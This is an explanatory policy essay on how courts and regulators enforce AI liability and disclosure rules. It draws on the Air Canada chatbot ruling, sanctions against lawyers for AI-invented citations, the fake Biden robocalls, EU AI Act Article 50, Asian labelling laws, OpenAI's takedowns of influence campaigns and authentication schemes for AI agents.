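Fees and caps apply to everyone who submits something, whereas courts and regulators can act only against someone who has broken a rule. How easily they can prove a breach depends on what the rule forbids. Liability rules hold a person or company responsible for false statements and harm, whatever tools they used. Disclosure rules require people to reveal that they used AI, so breaches are harder to prove when the content shows no sign of AI use.

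### Companies that paid for AI errors

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that a passenger could travel first and apply for the lower fare within 90 days of buying the ticket. Another page on the site ruled out applications after travel, and the airline refused to pay.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued, in effect, that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected the argument, held Air Canada responsible for all the information on its website, and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, or about C$812 with interest and fees. The decision of a small-claims tribunal does not bind other courts, but the reasoning would have been the same if an employee had typed the chatbot's answer.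 Moffatt needed no evidence beyond a screenshot of the conversation.

Deloitte's Australian firm repaid the final instalment of its fee for a government report on the system that penalises welfare recipients who miss their obligations. The government had agreed to pay about A$440,000 and published the report in 2025. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it credited a law professor with a book he had never heard of, on a subject outside her field. The book did not exist, and the report also contained other false references and a false quotation from a court judgment. A corrected version disclosed that the team had used an OpenAI model.

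Rudge immediately suspected AI, but the client would have had the same complaint if a human consultant had made up the book. An outsider found the report's errors for free, yet the refund covered only the last instalment, so the government still paid for most of the report.

### Lawyers and invented citations

Courts have punished lawyers for AI errors far more often than they have punished companies. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers relied on six court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000. He saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool, but existing rules made lawyers responsible for the accuracy of their filings.

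UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* cites a 2026 change to one American state's court rules that requires anyone filing a document to verify that the authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited". The rule applies whether a lawyer misremembered a case or a model made it up.

Penalties vary widely. In September 2026 a federal judge in Massachusetts barred a California lawyer from an insurance dispute because three filings contained fictitious citations. The lawyer also had to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*. In Delaware, a judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that the third, who was local counsel, had received the brief at the last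 minute and took responsibility for its errors anyway.

The French researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of court decisions about AI-invented material. It held 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). The number of cases per quarter fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth.

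The fall may turn out smaller than it looks, because Charlotin often finds cases late. The database held 2,184 cases on 12 October, according to the legal-software company Vaquill, and grew by 150 in the next six weeks. Only 117 cases date from the last quarter, so at least 33 of the additions date from earlier quarters.

Charlotin mostly credits better AI tools, though sanctions may also have made lawyers more careful. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, found in October 2025 that people representing themselves accounted for most of the American cases in the database. These litigants have no law licence to lose, and many use cheap AI tools because they cannot afford a lawyer.

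The database is also a poor guide to how many filings involve AI because, as Charlotin explains in *AI Hallucination Cases*, it covers neither all fake citations nor all use of AI in court. An invented case is easy to catch because the other side can look it up. If a model cites a real case but misstates what the judge decided, somebody has to read the judgment to catch the error. As models improve, lawyers will remain just as responsible for the models' errors, but opponents will have to work harder to find them.

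### The fake Biden calls

Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, thousands of voters received a phone call in which an AI-generated copy of President Biden's voice urged them to save their vote for November. Investigators used phone companies' records to trace the calls. Then a magician named Paul Carpenter told NBC News that he had made the recording for $150, and showed reporters messages and a payment record that pointed to Steve Kramer, a political consultant. Kramer admitted arranging the calls.

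The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telephone services, fined Kramer $6 million for falsifying the caller's number, which appeared to belong to a former chair of the state's Democratic Party. Lingo Telecom, a company that carried the calls, paid $1 million in a settlement. It had given the calls the highest rating in a system that lets telephone companies vouch for callers' numbers.

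In June 2025 a New Hampshire jury acquitted Kramer of all 22 criminal charges of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate. He said he had wanted to warn people about AI. His defence also argued that the national party had not approved the primary, so it was not a real election, and that Biden was not a declared candidate in it.

The regulator had to establish that Kramer had used a false number with wrongful intent, while the prosecutors had to persuade a jury, beyond reasonable doubt, that he had committed election crimes written with more ordinary cases in mind. Neither outcome depended on identifying the voice as AI, because Kramer admitted that it was. Even conclusive evidence of who made a fake may not secure a conviction if the offence charged does not quite fit the conduct.

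### Article 50 of the EU's AI Act

Europe's main disclosure rules are in Article 50 of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026. Providers must put a machine-readable mark in the images, audio, video and text that their systems generate, and make that content detectable as AI-generated. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update* lists exclusions from the marking rule, including source code, translations, short captions and standard editing that doesn't change the meaning.

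Deployers have a narrower duty. They must visibly label deepfakes, meaning realistic AI images, audio or video that could falsely appear authentic. They must also label AI text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), for example, an AI summary of an article about a town council's decision needs a label unless an editor has reviewed it, but an AI-written fantasy novel does not.

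The guidelines, which are not binding, also explain who counts as the deployer. If journalists use AI on a newspaper's behalf, the newspaper is the deployer, not the journalists. A company that orders an advertisement from an agency and lets the agency decide how to use AI is not a deployer. Private individuals who use AI for purely personal purposes don't have to label the output, even if they post a deepfake on social media. The provider of the tool must still mark the file, and other laws, such as defamation law, still apply.

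The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, it is the lower of the two. A large company with a turnover of €10 billion could owe up to €300 million, but a website that publishes unlabelled machine-written news and earns €200,000 a year could owe up to €6,000.

A voluntary Code of Practice sets out how to comply. Munch, a legal analyst at the European Audiovisual Observatory, writes in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* that providers who sign it commit to offering a way to check for their marks, and deployers who sign commit to using labels that people will notice. The Commission found the Code adequate on 8 July, according to Morais Leitão's *Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026).

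About 190 organisations had signed the Code by the end of July, roughly half of them small and recent companies. The European Commission names Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the providers, and Lufthansa and Getty Images among the deployers. Regulators will concentrate on whether signatories follow the Code, while other companies can expect more requests for information. But signatures are weak evidence that the rules work, because the people most likely to hide their use of AI have no reason to sign.

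### When an editor takes responsibility

AI text on matters of public interest needs no label if it has undergone human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. In these cases, the publisher's responsibility for the text legally replaces disclosure of how it was made.

The Commission interprets the conditions strictly. The reviewer must have relevant knowledge and examine the substance, which means at least checking the facts. Correcting the spelling is not enough, nor is having a written policy that nobody applies. If AI makes substantive changes after the editor has approved the text, the exception no longer applies. The publisher must also make it easy to find out who is responsible and how to contact them.

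Regulators can check much of this from records. If one editor approved 300 AI articles in an eight-hour day, they had an average of 96 seconds for each, hardly enough to read an article, let alone check its facts. A log of corrections or an interview with the editor could show the same thing, and none of this evidence weakens as models write better.

The exception also gives honest publishers a reason to review AI text properly. The experiments on disclosure found that readers believe and share AI-labelled content less. A newspaper can avoid that loss by reviewing its articles, which makes them more accurate and is a better use of its effort than arguing about how much AI help an article had.

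However, the exception only matters if the publisher admits using AI. A website with no editor can claim that people wrote everything, and the regulator must then prove AI was involved before it can ask about the review. Lawmakers could close this gap by requiring a responsible editor for all public-interest text, including human-written text. That rule would work even if nobody could recognise AI output, but it would also apply to an anonymous blogger who criticises the local police. South Korea's experience with real-name rules shows where this could lead.

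Deepfakes do not qualify for this exception. A broadcaster that has carefully reviewed an AI reconstruction of a plane crash must still label it if it looks like real footage. This is reasonable because viewers may mistake the reconstruction for evidence of the event, even if an editor has approved it.

### Labelling rules in China, India and South Korea

China's rules took effect on 1 September 2025 and reach further than Europe's. Providers must add visible labels and hidden data, and people who post AI content must declare it. Platforms must check for the hidden data. If they find it, they must tell viewers that the content is AI-generated. If they find none but the user declares AI use, they must label the content as possibly AI-generated. If there is neither but the platform detects other traces of AI, it must label the content as suspected AI output.

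The last of these duties fails when AI output leaves no traces. The rule for content without a visible label is more durable, because investigators can start from the provider's records instead of the content itself. A provider may supply such content at a user's request, but it must first make the user accept responsibility for labelling it, and must keep records of who received it for at least six months.

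In February 2026, China's internet regulator reported that enforcement of the labelling rules had led to action against more than 13,000 accounts and the removal of over 540,000 items. These totals do not show how much unlabelled content the platforms missed, or how many of the removed items people had made without AI.

India's rules took effect on 20 February 2026 and cover realistic synthetic images, audio and video, but not text alone. Services that create such content must label it. Large social networks must ask users whether a post is synthetic and use technical measures to check the answer. A platform that fails to meet its duties can lose its legal protection against claims over users' posts. The rules also cut the deadline for removing content after a court or government order from 36 hours to three.

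South Korea's law, in force since 22 January 2026, requires companies that offer AI products and services to label AI output. People who only use those products don't have to label what they make. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. Large foreign providers must appoint a representative in the country whom officials can contact.

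| Place | Who must act | What officials can check even if nobody can recognise AI content | What they cannot check this way |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Providers and professional deployers | Whether a known system marks its output, and who reviewed a text | Whether an unlabelled article came from AI |
| China | Providers, platforms and users | Whether providers add marks and keep records, and whether platforms read the marks | Whether platforms catch unmarked, undeclared content |
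| India | Services that create synthetic media, and platforms | Whether services add labels, and whether platforms ask users to declare | Whether a user's declaration is true |
| South Korea | Companies offering AI products and services | Whether a company's service labels its output | Whether someone has removed the label since |

South Korea's rule requires the least and is the easiest to enforce. India and China require more of platforms, but platforms cannot meet some of those requirements if detection fails. California's provenance laws, like South Korea's rule, mostly impose duties that officials can check compliance with by using a product.

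### Finding a breach without recognising the content

On 8 October 2026, OpenAI announced it had banned accounts behind two covert influence campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian. Its report, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, shows how much a provider can learn from its users' accounts.

The Russian operators ran a supposed research centre in Latin America. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the centre recruited local people who apparently did not know whom they were working for. Much of what the centre published was these recruits' own research. A perfect detector of AI text would have correctly classified that work as human and still missed the deception.

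The operators revealed themselves through their requests to ChatGPT. They mainly used it to write progress reports for an unknown superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). These reports described the centre and the persona that controlled it, but they also claimed credit for events the operators had nothing to do with, so OpenAI could not assume they were accurate. But the operators did use ChatGPT to produce some fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, and a few false claims spread widely enough to draw official denials.

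The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish articles and write to editors. OpenAI found nearly 100 articles under those names in about a dozen outlets. The earliest appeared in July 2025 and the latest in October 2026, so the campaign lasted over a year before OpenAI exposed it. OpenAI could not identify who was behind it.

An editor might have discovered the false names sooner by asking for a video call, a tax form or a bank account. AI can fake a face on a call, but a false identity is harder to maintain when it must also receive money and answer follow-up questions. The outlets differed in how much they checked. One persona posted in the community section of the American website Daily Kos, where staff do not review posts before publication.

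Ordinary copying can also expose an influence campaign. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI banned accounts that promoted a supposed expert institute. OpenAI checked 36 articles on the institute's website and found that 34 had been copied from elsewhere, according to Security Affairs' *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation*. OpenAI's models had not written the website's text, and anyone with a search engine could have found the originals.

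In the Biden case, Carpenter provided both an insider's account and proof of payment. Similar evidence could expose a publisher that denies using AI. Its bills might show that it pays for millions of words of model output a month, or a former employee might have kept the instructions for producing articles. Bills don't show which articles the model wrote, but they can justify a closer look. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach of Article 50 may complain to the authorities, so an employee does not have to be a victim to report one.

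Investigators usually cannot identify a person from a watermark. PPC Land explains that, under the Commission's guidelines, marks should show how content was made and not who made it, so providers should not process information about the creator to mark it. This protects users from surveillance, but investigators must then get the name from account records.

Account records also pose a serious privacy risk. OpenAI could expose these campaigns because it can examine what people type into ChatGPT. The same access could reveal a journalist's source or a dissident's plans if the company misused it or a government demanded the records. Limiting how long records are kept and requiring court orders for access can reduce this danger, but these measures also make some campaigns harder to find.

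### Tying AI agents to a responsible party

The reasoning in the Air Canada case suggests that a company should be responsible for an AI agent it deploys, just as it is for its chatbot. But the company can be hard to identify. If an agent orders goods by email and nobody pays, the seller may not know who deployed it.

Under the Commission's guidelines, agents that deal with people must disclose that they are AI and name the person they are acting for. William Fry, an Irish law firm, notes that the AI Act itself does not mention agents, so the guidelines fill a gap. A provider that cannot predict whether its agent will meet a person should design the agent to identify itself wherever such a meeting is reasonably likely.

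A name that an agent types into a message is easy to fake. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), by Tobin South and colleagues, proposes signed proof instead, by extending the standards that already let people sign in to one website with an account from another. Suppose Maria wants an agent to buy a train ticket for up to €300. A service that knows her identity would issue a signed record naming her, the agent and the limit. The railway's website could check the signature and refuse a purchase of €900. If Maria later denied authorising a €250 ticket, the railway could produce the record.

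Companies are starting to sell products of this kind. *Biometrics bridge human authorization and AI agent activity* (Burt, 2026) describes one that uses a fingerprint to authenticate the person behind an agent, and another based on signed authorisation. A fingerprint is good evidence that someone approved a request, but weaker evidence that they understood what the agent would do, especially if they approve dozens of requests a day.

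These records name a responsible person, which a personhood credential is designed to avoid. As a compromise, an issuer could keep Maria's name and release it only under a court order. She would be anonymous to the railway but not to the issuer, and a breach at the issuer could expose every agent she had used.

None of these schemes can force a dishonest operator to identify an agent. If an agent passes for a human customer, the seller will not know that the identification is missing. Sellers can protect themselves by setting the same requirement for every unknown customer, such as payment in advance or a verified business account. An agent without a responsible owner then gets no further than a person who refuses to give a name.

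### People the law cannot reach

When someone runs an open-weight model at home, the provider has no record of its use and no account to ban, and the user can switch off the watermark. Article 50 covers providers of complete AI systems, even those released under an open-source licence, but not someone who releases only a model or another component. Whoever builds a system from that model and offers it under their own name becomes a provider. This helps when the builder is a company that can be located, but not when it is an anonymous account.

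Even users of commercial models can switch to another model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes accounts that asked ChatGPT how to automate more of their work with DeepSeek, a Chinese company's model. It also describes an actor whom OpenAI had banned and who later appeared in a campaign that Anthropic exposed. OpenAI made the connection only because Anthropic had published its findings. Sharing such findings helps, but companies have no records to share when people run models on their own computers.

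Deployers outside the EU are also hard to penalise. Article 50 covers them if they expect their AI output to reach people in the Union, so it could apply to a professional propagandist in Moscow, but a European regulator would have little chance of collecting the fine. OpenAI does not offer its models in Russia, yet the operators got access through VPNs. Banning their accounts and exposing the false centre probably did more than a penalty could have, because the centre depended on looking independent.

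Some offenders do not pay even when courts can identify them. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* describes a New York case in which a judge ended the litigation by ruling against a lawyer's side because of false AI citations. After the lawyer gave the lawyers who had uncovered the citations the "runaround" when they tried to collect, the judge ordered him to pay them nearly $39,000. If a lawyer with a known address and a licence can delay payment, a fine is unlikely to deter an anonymous seller with no savings.

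Governments can respond by holding a more reachable company responsible, as the American regulator did with Lingo Telecom. This works well if the company can check something specific, such as whether a customer is entitled to use a telephone number. But a company that has to judge whether a post is unlabelled AI output may protect itself by removing anything doubtful.

If a platform expects to lose $1,000 in legal costs by leaving up an unlawful post, but only $1 in business by removing a lawful one, it saves money by removing every post with more than about a 0.1% chance of being unlawful. At that threshold, it could delete nearly 1,000 lawful posts for each unlawful one. India pushes platforms toward removing too many posts by combining a three-hour deadline with the possible loss of legal protection, although the deadline applies to posts that a court or the government has already ordered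 them to remove.

Under Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, platforms that only carry other people's content are not deployers, so they cannot be fined if a user fails to label content, although the Commission encourages them to preserve marks and labels. A private individual who posts a deepfake has no duty to label it either. If the deepfake harms someone, the victim must rely on other laws, such as defamation or the EU's rules on illegal content, and may first have to find out who posted it.
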